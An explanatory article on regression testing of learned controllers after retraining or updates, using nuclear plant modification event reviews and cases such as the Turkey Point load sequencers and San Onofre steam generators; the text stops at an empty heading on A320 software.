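# Regression testing of learned controllers after updates or retraining in safety-critical systems

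## Learned controllers, updates and regression tests

A controller is the part of a machine or plant that turns measurements, such as a speed, a temperature or a camera image, into commands that set a steering angle, a valve or a motor. A learned controller acquires this mapping through training instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It is often a neural network, a calculation whose results depend on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build learned controllers for vehicles, aircraft, industrial plants and robots. Such a system is safety-critical if a wrong command can injure people or wreck equipment.

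Controllers are usually updated after they enter use. An update is any change to a controller in use, including a change to a component that feeds it or acts on its output. Any update can cause a regression, which is a failure of the new version in a situation that the old version handled correctly. Engineers look for regressions by rerunning a stored set of tests after each change, a practice developed for ordinary software. How well it works for controllers depends on how the controller was produced, which conditions the tests cover, and whether anyone has written down what the controller should do.

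### How a learned controller works

In a simple example, a pump fills a tank with cooling water, a plant draws water from it, and once a second a controller reads the water level and sets the pump speed. The controller operates in a closed loop, meaning that each of its actions changes what it observes next. In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, a study of simulated humanoid robots, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) write the next state as sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ), a function of the current state, the action and a disturbance. For the tank, s is the water level, a is the pump speed and d is the plant's demand for water.

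The loop matters for testing because small errors can add up. Suppose the tank has a floor area of ten square metres, and a new version of the controller pumps in one litre a second too much at every level. Given the same stored sensor readings, the old and new versions will produce nearly equal pump speeds, but in the running plant the level will rise by 36 centimetres an hour until the tank overflows.

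Developers train controllers in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. A reward for the tank might add a point for every second the level stays between two marks and subtract something for each abrupt change of pump speed. Because the developers specify the reward rather than the behaviour, training does not enforce any requirement that the reward omits.

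The other way is imitation, in which developers record what a skilled operator observed and the action the operator took each time, then adjust the weights until the network's outputs match those actions. A good operator seldom lets the tank run low, so the records contain few examples of how to refill a nearly empty one. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes the same weakness in driving models trained on human data, where a difference between training and deployment can push the car into situations with sparse data and insufficient recovery actions.

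### Kinds of update

Engineers can change the tank's controller in at least these ways:

- They retrain it from the start, for example with a new reward that also penalises wear on the pump.
- They fine-tune it, which means that they keep the present weights and continue training on a narrow set of cases, such as the nights on which the level swung too widely.
- They add new data, say the operator's records from an unusually hot summer, and repeat the old training procedure.
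- They change a component that feeds the controller. A new level sensor averages its readings over ten seconds, so the controller now acts on old information.
- They change a component that acts on its output. A replacement pump delivers more water at the same commanded speed.

Fine-tuning carries its own risk, even though it starts from weights that already work. In the small simulated tasks of *SafeAdapt* (2026), a trained policy handled its first task perfectly, but after either of two standard methods was used to adapt it to a second task, it chose unsafe actions in some critical situations of the first.

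Changes to neighbouring components are easy to overlook because the network's weights stay the same. For example, Li and Liu's humanoid robots use a base controller and several corrective skills, each with an entry rule that determines when it takes over after a push. Li and colleagues left the skills unchanged and refitted only the entry rules, without the constraint that had kept new skills away from situations the robot already survived. Of 83 recorded successful runs, 46 then took a different course, and eight of those no longer finished.

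Replacing one module in a chain can have a similar effect. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that reach, grasp, lift and place an object, with a separate network for each phase. When only the reaching network was replaced, the change in the whole chain's success rate ranged from a loss of 59 percentage points to a gain of 55. The other three networks were unchanged, but they now started from different positions.

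### Regression testing in ordinary software

A regression suite is the stored set of tests that engineers rerun after every update. NASA's *SWE-191*, the entry on regression testing in the agency's software engineering handbook, says the suite should include unit tests, integration tests, and tests that once reproduced a defect, which are kept so that engineers will notice if the defect returns. Nuclear plant staff run a related test, the post-modification test, after a change and before the equipment returns to service.

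Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an observed behaviour is correct. For a program that computes an average, the oracle is the right number. For the tank, it might be a rule that the level stays between two marks for an hour. Qin and colleagues point out that for many robot tasks, success is rarely easy to check automatically. Given an oracle, engineers can compare two versions test by test. A test case that the old version passed and the new version fails is called a negative flip. Qin and colleagues use a coarser measure and count a regression when the average success rate of a chain drops. An average can hide negative flips if the new version gains as many cases as it loses.

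Large test suites can take hours or weeks to run, so software engineers have long tried to rerun only the tests that a change could affect. The classic source, *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997), presents a selection method and a proof of what it guarantees. The method represents the program as a graph in which each statement is a node and each possible step from one statement to the next is an edge. While the old version runs, a tool records which edges each test follows. After the change, the tool walks through the old and new graphs together from the entry point, comparing the text of the statements. Wherever the text differs, it selects every test that followed the edge leading to that statement.

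Their own example is a short procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file should return 0, a file containing −1 should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3 should return 2. A programmer then adds a statement to the error branch and mistakenly deletes one that runs only for valid numbers. The method selects the test with −1 and the test with three numbers. It skips the empty file because the program executes the same statements as before on that input.

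A program that runs the same statements on the same input under the same conditions must give the same result, so a test that runs none of the changed code cannot reveal a new fault. Rothermel and Harrold call a selection method safe if it omits no test in the suite that would reveal a fault in the new version. They prove the method safe by assuming that the old version passed all the tests, the expected results still apply, and the engineers hold everything except the code constant. The method selected an average of 55.6% of the tests for seven small programs of at most 512 lines, but only 4.8% for a game program of 49,316 lines.

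Selecting fewer tests than this is risky. For one faulty version in their study, 4,658 tests ran changed code, but only three of them exposed the fault. An engineer who picked one of the 4,658 at random would have had a 0.064% chance of finding it.

### Why a neural network defeats the tracing

The source code of a neural network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. Retraining leaves the code unchanged and alters the weights, which usually sit in a separate file. A tool that compares statements would therefore find no difference and select no tests. Engineers could instead treat the weights as part of the code, much as Rothermel and Harrold treat variable declarations. The basic form of their method selects every test that enters a procedure with a changed declaration. A refined form selects only the tests that reach a statement using the changed variable, but practically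 every input to a network passes through the weights, so the tool would still select the whole suite.

Some units of a network output zero on a given input, and the weights behind them then have no effect. Looking at single weights could therefore help with test selection if an update altered only a handful of them, but one training run can alter them all. According to Li and colleagues, retraining moves every trajectory a little and leaves no list of what moved, so engineers must repeat every test downstream. Qin and colleagues conclude that the structure of the program cannot guarantee safe selection, so engineers have to measure whether a selection method misses regressions.

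The 1997 proof requires identical conditions for both versions. A simulator can supply them, but nobody can make a physical plant repeat the previous day's water demand second by second.

Engineers therefore need to rerun the full test suite on a retrained controller. NASA already has a similar requirement for safety-critical code, where engineers must repeat all safety tests even after a minor change. But the full suite contains only the tests that someone thought to store.

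### Operating envelope and design basis

A description of the system's operating envelope and published guidance on verification help engineers judge what the suite should contain. The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the makers intend a system to work; for road vehicles it is called the operational design domain. For the tank, it might be demand between 0 and 40 litres a second, water between 5 and 35 degrees, and a working level sensor. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, which gives guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios within the defined environment, using test data that the developers kept apart from the training data. Someone must therefore define the scenarios and the environment first.

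The design basis also documents the functions a system must perform, the conditions and accidents it must withstand, and the values and reasons behind its design limits. Suppose the tank must supply 20 litres a second for 30 minutes after a power cut stops the pump. That takes 36 cubic metres of water, or 3.6 metres of depth. The outlet sits 0.4 metres above the floor, so the level must never fall below 4.0 metres.

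If the document were missing and only the habit of staying near 4 metres remained, a learned controller might save electricity by letting the level sink to 3.5 metres each night, and ordinary operation would not reveal the danger. The calculation above shows that a power cut on such a night would end the water supply after about 26 minutes. Few learned controllers come with such a calculation, and finding something testers can use in its place is a separate problem.

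### Three failures to keep apart

The simplest failure is a regression inside the tested conditions. For example, the old version passed the suite's test at a demand of 30 litres a second, but the new version lets the tank run low in the same test. Rerunning the suite exposes this negative flip if the oracle is sound.

The suite can't detect a regression that appears only outside the tested conditions. Suppose the level sensor freezes for a minute while demand falls. The old version happened to hold the pump steady, the new one runs it at full speed, and no stored test includes a frozen sensor. Passing the suite is weak evidence about such cases, and how weak is a statistical question. Engineers can still catch the failure with a back-to-back test, in which they run both versions on the same inputs and examine where they differ. This method is convenient because they don't need to know the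 correct outputs in advance, but they do have to generate a situation in which the sensor freezes.

The nightly dip to 3.5 metres is different because it can be present in every version. It is also a latent fault, meaning one that has no effect until particular conditions occur, here a power cut at night. Let Y(C, q) = 1 if controller C does the right thing in situation q, and 0 if it does not. A regression is a situation where Y(old, q) = 1 and Y(new, q) = 0. When a fault is present in every version, both values are 0 in the situations it affects, so comparing versions cannot reveal it.

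A back-to-back test does not use Y. It only checks whether two versions behave differently, so it flags nothing if both sink to 3.5 metres. If one sinks to 3.5 metres and the other to 3.4, the test flags a difference, but an engineer who takes the old version as the standard will read it as a slight deviation from correct behaviour. To conclude that both are wrong, the engineer needs to get the 4.0-metre figure from another source. Comparing more versions does not help if all of them were trained with a reward that ignores power cuts.

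Guan and Li's driving experiment shows how the cases divide when testers have an independent oracle. Their oracle counted a simulated drive as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area. They tested a controller on 1,708 scenarios based on recorded urban traffic, used reinforcement learning to retrain all its weights on other scenarios it had driven unsafely, and then tested the new version on the same 1,708 scenarios.

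| | Retrained version safe | Retrained version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original version safe (1,464) | 871 | 593 |
| Original version unsafe (244) | 111 | 133 |

The 593 cases at the top right are negative flips. This is a very high number. The retrained version was the baseline against which Guan and Li presented their own method, so careful developers would probably do better. The 133 cases at the bottom right matter more for this distinction. Both versions fail in them, so a report of regressions would omit them all. Some may have been impossible for any controller to handle safely. Identifying them as failures required the collision check, which does not depend on either version.

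Without such a check, a fault shared by all versions may be discovered only after an accident or a near miss. Investigators then carry out a root-cause analysis, which works back from the event to the decisions and omissions without which it would not have happened. For the tank, the analysis would go back past every update to the original reward, which left out the power cut.

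## What reviews of modified nuclear plants found

Nuclear plant operators have dealt with updates for much longer than developers of learned controllers have. They work from a documented design basis, test equipment after they change it, and must report certain failures to their regulators. Several groups of analysts have studied those reports to find out why the failures happened and why tests missed the problems. Most of the reports concern pumps, valves, relays and cables, so they are relevant to learned controllers only where the weakness was in the testing and could also affect tests of software.

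### The European study of modifications

*Analysis of Events related to Modifications of Nuclear Power Plants* (Zerger, 2012) summarises a study by the European Clearinghouse, which European nuclear regulators set up to share operating experience. The study defined modifications broadly, to include permanent and temporary changes to equipment, process software, operating limits, procedures and management systems. After screening reports from before 2010, the analysts kept 133 of 1,160 from an international database and 250 of 817 that US plant operators had filed with their regulator. They added 267 French and 119 German reports, for a total of 769 events.

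The published breakdown covers only the 133 international reports. It assigns each one to the step of the modification that went wrong.

| Step | Share of the 133 reports |
|---|---|
| Design | 41% |
| Implementation | 29% |
| Tests | 11% |
| Documentation | 8% |
| Fabrication and supply | 8% |
| Training | 1% |
| Modification left unfinished | 1% |
| Change not identified as a modification | 1% |

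The share of these faults that got past testing is probably much higher than the 11% listed for tests. If an engineer miscalculates an alarm setting and the test after the change does not reveal it, the event would normally count as a design failure. Zerger concludes that post-modification tests should be broad enough to catch design errors, as well as side effects missed in the earlier assessment.

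On average, about four years passed between a modification and the discovery of the fault. Zerger could calculate this from only 69 of the 133 reports, because the others do not give the date of the modification. The figure leaves out faults still undiscovered at the end of 2009, which lowers the average. It also leaves out most faults that tests catch on the first day, because these seldom lead to a report, so it is probably too high as an average for all faults.

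The time a fault goes undetected can also vary widely around the average. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Failures due to Nuclear Power Plant Modifications* (2020) covers 53 events in which a modification damaged or disabled several similar components through one shared cause. The events came from an international database of about 1,700. The agency's analysts could establish the time until failure or detection for 37 of them. It was about a year or less in 25 events and more than four years in six. If the European events are similar, most of the faults were discovered fairly soon and a minority went undetected for a very long time.

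### What the tests left out

Zerger's main advice is to test under conditions as close as possible to those of real operation and accidents, and to cover the full range of boundary conditions, such as the highest pressure or lowest supply voltage that the equipment must tolerate. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022) reviews 59 events in which normal periodic tests could not have detected the fault. In one, a manufacturer's staff put the wrong grease in motor-operated valves. The valves passed their regular tests at ordinary temperatures but might have jammed in the heat of an accident. In another, a valve had more friction than its designers had expected, which mattered only at emergency pressures. Plant staff could not recreate those pressures, so the analysts suggested a laboratory test instead.

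Plants also run routine surveillance tests, which check at fixed intervals that equipment still works. Zerger warns that before reusing these tests after a modification, staff should check whether they cover every aspect of the changed system. In one of the agency's cases, which resembles the earlier tank example, staff replaced both level transmitters on a tank without updating the calibration procedure, and the new transmitters then misread the level. The functional test could not reveal the error because it only simulated draining the tank, but actually draining it could have. Testing a learned controller with simulated sensor signals carries the same risk, since the simulation may contain the same wrong assumption as the controller.

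The choice of test oracle also matters. For a new valve, Zerger recommends checking whether water flows, because the position indicator may be wrong. For a new instrument, staff should confirm where practical that its reading changes with the measured quantity. Zerger also asks them to check connected safety systems that the modification was not supposed to affect. The agency's 2020 review describes one such unintended effect. Engineers added an interlock to an emergency shutdown system so that staff could test the system without shutting down the reactor. Design errors accumulated, and the finished interlock disabled the shutdown function. The fault lasted for more than two years.

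For new or modified software, Zerger recommends extensive testing in the plant where it will run, in addition to the vendor's laboratory tests. These tests should include any computer interface used for diagnosis or maintenance, because it can affect the system in unexpected ways. Zerger also recommends testing all possible combinations of data inputs. This may be feasible for a simple relay, but it is impractical for most learned controllers. A controller with ten inputs that can each take 100 values has 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to try, and they may miss conditions they did not anticipate.

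The agency's analysts sorted the 59 events in its 2022 review by what was wrong with the testing, and an event could fall into several groups. In 16 events, the tests did not cover enough: 11 missed some aspect of the system as a whole, three missed an operating mode, and two missed an operating condition. Another group of 33 events had problems with the quality assurance of procedures, and four of these involved a problem with updating procedures after a modification. The events included two pumps that could not deliver their maximum design flow for 14 years because of wrong valve settings, and a battery system that lacked the capacity for certain operating modes for over 24 years.

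The agency concluded that inadequate test intervals had caused none of the events, although it described the yearly test of one sticking valve as too infrequent. Apart from that case, running the same tests more often would not have helped. Similarly, running a regression suite more often does not help if it lacks the relevant case. The analysts selected these events because the tests were inadequate, so the numbers cannot be used to estimate how common inadequate tests are.

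### The same change in every copy

Safety systems in nuclear plants usually have two or more copies of each important component, so that a single failure does no harm. A modification can remove this protection if staff make the same mistake in every copy. In the agency's 2020 review, all the copies failed completely in 12 of the 53 events, or 23%, compared with about 9% of events in the whole database.

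The agency therefore recommends that plants modify one set of equipment and put it through the annual tests before changing the others. In at least one event, this helped staff find a problem with new transmitters before installing them in the third redundant system. Sending new weights to every vehicle in a fleet at the same time removes that protection.

A modification that has already worked at another plant also needs testing. Zerger recommends the same level of quality control for it, because the equipment or operating conditions may differ between plants.

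### Changes that nobody treated as modifications

Plants run post-modification tests only if someone recognises that a modification has happened. In one of Zerger's cases, workers removed an unconnected spare wire from a junction box to make the area safer for staff, and accidentally cut the wire next to it, which was in use. Because they had done the job outside the modification process, nobody reviewed it or tested the circuit afterwards. Later, operators could not start an emergency cooling system from the control room.

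Such cases make up about 1% of the 133 reports, or one or two events. The true share may be higher, because a change that nobody recorded as a modification is hard to link to a later failure.

Replacement parts can cause similar problems. The agency's 2022 review describes a case in which staff replaced the timing relays of some circuit breakers with relays from another manufacturer, without realising that the new relays needed different wiring. The breakers would have failed to switch in one scenario for restoring power.

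Zerger also wants plants to treat a new use of unchanged equipment as a modification. By that rule, moving a learned controller to a new city or a new type of plant would require reassessing it, even if its weights stayed the same.

### When every segment passes and the whole fails

Engineers often test a long chain of equipment in parts because testing the whole chain would be disruptive. *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* (Lochbaum, 2014), an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a backup system that stops the nuclear reaction by pumping a boron solution into the reactor. To keep the solution out of the reactor during testing, staff test the pump by circulating liquid through a small separate tank, then test the circuit that starts the pump, and finally test the valves that open the way to the reactor. Lochbaum points out that successful tests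 of each part do not always ensure that the whole system will work.

The simplest reason is a gap between the segments. In January 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to all holders of reactor licences about this problem in Generic Letter 96-01, *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits*. Its main example was the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan, where staff reviewed their procedures in July 1994. They had separate tests for the electrical and instrumentation parts of the circuit that starts the pumps that remove residual heat from the reactor, but neither test included the conductors between the two parts.

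Tests can also miss faults in parallel paths. The Fermi staff found that an emergency diesel generator could start through several logic paths and that their procedures did not test these separately. If a test activates two paths at once, the diesel starts even when one is broken.

Segment tests can also miss a fault when there is no gap between the segments. Suppose the test of A to B accepts any voltage at B between 20 and 28 volts, while the test of B to C always supplies 24. If the circuit delivers 21 volts in service and the relay at C needs 22, both tests pass but the relay never closes. Replacing the reaching network in Qin and colleagues' robots could create a similar mismatch, and testing each network from its usual starting positions would not reveal it.

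The NRC asked plant operators to compare their circuit drawings with their test procedures and make sure the tests covered every relevant part of the logic, including parallel paths and bypasses. It estimated that the paperwork would take an average of 2,000 hours per response. In its letter, the NRC also reminded operators to carry out full functional tests after modifying a logic circuit and not to rely on routine surveillance. The published draft, *Proposed Generic Communication Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1995), did not include that reminder.

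The comparison works because a circuit has a drawing that shows every path. For a learned controller, engineers can make this comparison only for its connections to sensors and other equipment.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1995), in *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"*, agreed that the NRC needed to address the problem, but thought the agency's existing inspections were a better way to do so than the letter. Two members wrote separately in favour of issuing it.

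The letter also documents untested equipment more than actual failures. In most cases, the circuits worked properly once staff tested them in full. NRC staff thought the tests had probably missed only very small portions of the circuits, and they knew of no event in which such a gap had made a safety system unavailable. The 11 events with gaps at the system level in the agency's 2022 review are better evidence that gaps in testing can conceal real faults.

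### Maintenance and original design

The Clearinghouse later studied two related groups of events. Ballesteros (2016), in *Events Related to Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed 921 events from 2002 to 2013. The most common root causes were incorrect maintenance work (27%), deficient written procedures or documents (19%) and deficient management or organisation (17%). Inadequate testing after maintenance ranked low in all four databases. Ballesteros still recommends exhaustive tests and says plants should by default test equipment against its most limiting performance requirements.

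This is close to Zerger's advice. The low ranking does not contradict it, because a mechanic's mistake counts as incorrect work whether or not a test could have caught it. But the maintenance study provides no statistical evidence that poor testing is a leading cause of events.

Stručić (2017), in *Summary report of events related to design deficiency*, examined 774 events, most of which stemmed from the original plant design. The main problem was what the study calls unanalysed conditions. In most of these events, the designers had failed to identify something that could start or worsen an accident, or a way a safety system could fail during one. Such faults, like the nightly dip in the tank's water level, are present before the first modification.

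In the international reports, such faults most often came to light through an event with actual consequences, and the share discovered this way rose between 1990 and 2013. In the US, French and German reports, a much higher proportion came to light through reviews, maintenance and similar work. This suggests that searching the design documents, if they exist, can reveal faults before they cause an accident. However, Stručić notes that unanalysed conditions may be so common in the US reports partly because the US has stricter reporting criteria and a stronger review process.

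### Why event reports give no failure rates

These reviews can't show how likely a modification is to cause a failure, because the databases contain only failures that someone discovered and reported, not the total number of modifications. Zerger makes this point about types of equipment. Mechanical components account for 41% of the international reports, and instrumentation and control for 28%. But if plants had modified mechanical components five times as often as instrumentation and control, a change to instrumentation and control would have been about 3.4 times as likely to lead to a report. For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these databases how often post-modification tests succeed.

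The causes are uncertain too, because analysts assigned them afterwards from written reports, and much depends on the question they were answering. In Zerger's study, events were classified by the step that had failed, and 11% were placed under tests. For the agency's 2020 review, analysts identified what could be improved and could name several areas for one event. Testing after the modification received 20 of the 80 marks, or 25%, slightly behind component design with 22. The two sets of events are different, but the difference in questions probably explains some of the gap between 11% and 25%. Hindsight may also contribute, since a missing test is easy to identify once the fault is known.

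The categories also depend on national practice. Ballesteros explains that the German database classifies every event involving a replaced component as planned maintenance, which makes maintenance look different in the German data than in other countries' data.

The reviews also do not independently confirm one another. The three Clearinghouse studies draw on the same four databases, and the United States, France and Germany also take part in the agency's project, so some events may appear more than once. The agency's analysts found their 53 modification events partly by searching for keywords and would have missed reports that used other words.

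Reviews of digital control systems would be the most useful for learned controllers, but there is little evidence on these systems. Zerger had too few events involving process software to conclude anything about how long the faults stayed hidden. The agency's 2020 review describes one case where a software design error in newly installed digital protection relays disabled two of four pumps. Its analysts thought better tests of the software and the modified system could have detected the error. Slides from the agency's project, *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, list digital instrumentation and control among the equipment on which the participating countries were still exchanging data.

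## Cases in which testing after a modification missed the fault

Zerger's statistics show that many faults remain undetected after post-modification testing, but a label such as "design" does not explain how the tests missed them. The four cases below show more about how this happens. Three come from US nuclear plants and one from airliners, and none involves a learned controller.

### The load sequencers at Turkey Point

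Turkey Point is a nuclear plant in Florida with two reactors, Units 3 and 4. If outside power fails, diesel generators must run the emergency pumps and fans, and starting everything at once could overload a generator. A device called a load sequencer therefore disconnects the equipment and restarts what is needed in a fixed order. It also starts emergency equipment if the reactor loses cooling water while outside power is available. Each reactor has two sequencers, labelled A and B. The plant's operator, Florida Power & Light, put four new sequencers into service in September and October 1991. They were programmable industrial controllers, and no other utility had bought this design from the supplier.

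The utility also wanted the sequencers to test themselves continuously. Each one ran a 16-hour cycle, simulating a different emergency every hour and checking its own logic without starting any equipment. The specification required it to stop the self-test and respond if a real emergency signal arrived.

The utility explained what went wrong in a report to the NRC, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic Places Both Units Outside the Design Basis* (1995). The fault involved a latch, which is a piece of logic that stays set once a signal has set it. Operators had to be able to cancel the emergency signal after an accident without stopping the equipment it had started, and the designer used a latch that blocked certain commands to make this possible. According to an inspection report by the NRC (1994), the block was needed only when outside power had failed, but the designer mistakenly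 applied it to accidents with power available as well. The failure then took four steps:

1. The self-test simulates a loss of cooling water combined with a power failure, and the simulated signal sets the latch.
2. At least 15 seconds later, a real safety-injection signal arrives, calling for pumps to force water into the reactor.
3. The sequencer ends the self-test and removes the simulated signal, as intended.
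4. The real signal now keeps the latch set, and the latch blocks the start commands that the same signal should have triggered.

Five of the hourly steps simulated this combination, so a sequencer with its self-test on was inoperable for about five hours in every 16. Four of those steps blocked signals from the sequencer's own reactor and one blocked signals from the other. At a random moment, a sequencer therefore had a 25% chance of failing to respond to its own reactor and about a 6% chance of failing to respond to the other. The fault had no effect if outside power had really failed.

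### How the fault surfaced

On 3 November 1994, with Unit 3 at full power and Unit 4 shut down for refuelling, plant staff ran an integrated test, which sends an emergency signal through the whole chain and starts the actual pumps. Sequencer 3A should have started its injection pump three seconds after the signal from Unit 4, but the pump did not start. About an hour later, the sequencer passed its manual test. Engineers then reproduced the failure on an identical sequencer in the training centre. By 3:45 p.m., staff had switched off the self-test on all four sequencers.

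The sequencers had faced several earlier demands, which the NRC inspectors listed in their chronology.

| Date | Demand | Self-test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1992 | Unintended safety-injection signal, Unit 4 | Off | Correct |
| August 1992 | Power failure during Hurricane Andrew | Off | Correct |
| November 1992 | Power failure, Unit 3 | Accounts differ | Correct |
| November 1992 | Integrated test, Unit 3 | On | Passed |
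| May 1993 | Integrated test, Unit 4 | On | Passed |
| May 1994 | Unintended safety-injection signal, Unit 3 | On | One pump did not start |
| May 1994 | Integrated test, Unit 3 | Not stated | Passed |
| November 1994 | Integrated test, Unit 4 | On | One pump did not start |

The two power failures could not have revealed the fault in any mode, so it does not matter here that the inspectors recorded the self-test as on during the November 1992 failure and the utility recorded it as off. The integrated tests could have revealed the fault, but only if the signal arrived during one of the five affected hours. If each test had a one in four chance of exposing the fault, three tests would all pass 42% of the time.

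The self-test was off for much of 1992 because its steps, which at first came every three minutes, had worn out some relays. The utility changed the interval to an hour and switched the self-test back on in November 1992 at Unit 3 and May 1993 at Unit 4. Both versions contained the faulty latch, so a back-to-back test of the two would not have flagged it.

Staff came close to finding the fault in May 1994, when a false signal at Unit 3 started all the equipment except one pump, which sequencer 4A should have started. The utility described the response in slides attached to *Meeting Summary* (Herschoff, 1994), the NRC's record of a meeting about the case. Operators followed their procedure and reset the sequencer before anyone had looked at its state. Engineers could not reproduce the failure in later tests, so they ruled out the sequencer's controller as the cause and replaced two suspect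 relays. The sequencer then passed further tests. After November, engineers could reproduce the May failure at will on the training sequencer. The tests after the repair were misleading because nobody had recreated the self-test step that was running when the pump failed to start.

The integrated test also carried a risk. During the November test, operators mistakenly disabled the automatic start of two injection pumps for 2 hours and 39 minutes while Unit 3 was at full power. Several operators noticed the alarms but assumed they were part of the test.

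### Why verification missed it

The testers had a sound oracle, because the specification stated what should happen when a real signal interrupted a self-test. However, they did not try real signals during every self-test sequence, either at the factory or after installation. According to the utility's slides, engineers had verified the logic in only two states and had not reviewed the transition from self-testing to responding.

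One slide pairs 12 kinds of real signal with 16 test steps, giving 192 combinations. By the utility's count of affected events and steps, the fault blocked the response in 13 of them. The fault appeared 15 seconds into a step, so engineers could probably have tried all 192 combinations on a spare sequencer within a few days.

They had tried some of them. In *Reply to Notice of Violation*, Goldberg (1995), president of the utility's nuclear division, wrote that this testing and the extensive verification programme had given "a false confidence" in the design review. He also admitted that the utility had introduced a complex new technology without enough expertise to review its design. Independent consultants hired by the utility criticised the verification plan for relying almost entirely on testing. They thought the flaw would have been more likely to be found with more analysis of the requirements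 and the design.

The designer and the independent verifier were best placed to foresee the problem, but Turkey Point had also received a warning. The Millstone plant found a related weakness in the automatic testing of its sequencers in 1992, and the NRC alerted the industry in February 1993. Turkey Point staff closed the matter in January 1994 without addressing their own self-test. The utility later argued that its sequencers differed from Millstone's, partly because they were designed to leave test mode when a real signal arrived, although this was the function that had failed.

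### Two more faults in the same software

In December 1994, the utility told the NRC that the defect came from a "unique and isolated design error". It had already repeated the functional tests with the self-test off and concluded that the sequencers were safe in that mode. Over the next six months, engineers found two more faults, and both could occur with the self-test off.

The consultants found one of the faults in January 1995 while reviewing the software. It affected the pumps that spray water inside the reactor building to lower the pressure after an accident. The sequencer started these pumps in a slot that ended about 13 seconds after the safety-injection signal, if a second signal indicated very high pressure. If the pressure signal arrived late in the slot, the start command was cut short. If it arrived within a window of about 60 milliseconds just before the slot ended, the command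 could be too brief to close the pump's circuit breaker. Other equipment did not have this problem because its start command had a fixed length.

Testing would probably never have found this fault. The utility doubted that anyone could demonstrate it repeatedly, even with sophisticated timing equipment. Covering two minutes of possible arrival times in 60-millisecond steps would take 2,000 runs for this pair of signals alone. The utility estimated a 1 in 2,000 chance that the signals would arrive with the timing that triggers the fault, well below the chance it gave for both spray systems failing for other reasons. Operators could also start the pumps by hand.

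Engineers found the other fault in June 1995, while checking the planned repair for the first two. It involved the breakers that supply power to smaller emergency equipment, including cooling fans for the Unit 4 diesel generators. If a safety-injection signal arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a power failure, the sequencer sent the breakers a close command while an unnecessary open command was still active. A protective circuit in each breaker then blocked the close command, and the sequencer did not repeat it. In the worst case, this would happen in all four sequencers, and the Unit 4 diesels would begin to overheat after about 14 minutes unless operators intervened.

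The consultants' review was much better than testing at finding the spray-pump fault, but it missed the breaker fault. The third problem was found only when another modification was carefully checked, nearly four years after the sequencers entered service.

None of the three faults caused an accident. The utility estimated that the self-test fault had raised the yearly probability of core damage by 3.2%, assuming that operators would usually start the pumps themselves. In simulator exercises without a power failure, operators did so within 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

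### Unchecked software at Indian Point 3

NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) describes a fault in a backup system at Indian Point 3 in New York. The system starts pumps to supply cooling water if the reactor fails to shut down when it should. The plant already had a test that could find the fault, but nobody ran an adequate test after the modification.

On 8 July 1992, a technician from the supplier, Foxboro, reinstalled the system's hard drive and loaded an uncontrolled copy of the software that he had with him. The utility had neither kept the approved version for the plant nor arranged for Foxboro to keep one. The technician tried to adapt his copy, but the system did not restart properly and failed a test. While correcting the problem, he accidentally put a required 40-second delay in the wrong place in the logic. He did not document the work, and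 nobody retested the actual logic afterwards.

The six-monthly test on 31 December revealed that the delay was missing. For almost six months before then, the pumps would not have started automatically under certain conditions. This was a regression in the strict sense, and running the existing logic test in July would have exposed it as a negative flip. The technician and the utility could both have foreseen the risk, because they knew someone had edited safety software by hand.

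The same notice describes a test that found a fault. At the FitzPatrick plant, also in New York, staff replaced faulty circuit cards in a temperature monitoring system in November 1991. A checkout test the next day showed that one module had the wrong software setting. The module would have discarded any reading that differed from the average by more than 10%, when the limit should have been 100%. If one area had become unusually hot, the system might have discarded the readings that showed it.

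### The replacement steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at both reactors of its San Onofre plant. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water flows through thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. On 31 January 2012, after Unit 3 had operated for about a year with its new generators, alarms showed that reactor water was leaking inside one of them. Inspections found unexpected tube wear in both units.

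The NRC sent a special inspection team, which reported its findings in *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), inspection report 05000361/2012007. In a press release on the report, the NRC (2012) attributed the excessive wear to faulty computer modelling and manufacturing issues.

The manufacturer, Mitsubishi, had used one program, FIT-III, to calculate how water and steam flowed around the tubes, and another, FIVATS, to calculate the resulting vibration. In a letter to Mitsubishi, the NRC explained that FIT-III gave flow speeds for wide gaps, while FIVATS needed speeds for narrow gaps. Mitsubishi did not convert the speeds. The same flow moves faster through a narrower gap, so the unconverted speeds were presumably too low, which would make the tubes look more stable than they were.

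The design work had therefore misrepresented the actual flow around the tubes at power. A short test before the reactors returned to service could hardly have measured wear that took months to develop, although vibration measurements might have given a warning. The NRC (2013) wrote in the letter accompanying a later inspection report that Edison's staff had repeatedly questioned FIT-III before accepting the design. Mitsubishi's own consultants also raised concerns about the program, but Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all of those concerns. However, nobody had seen this type of rapid wear in such steam generators before, so a test based only on past failures might not have checked for it.

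Edison estimated that a member of the public received 0.00005 millirem from the leak, which the NRC compared with an annual limit of 100 millirem. The agency still found a violation of its design-control rules. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), a separate inquiry examined how the NRC had overseen Edison's use of the rule on making changes without prior approval.

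### The A320 software replacement

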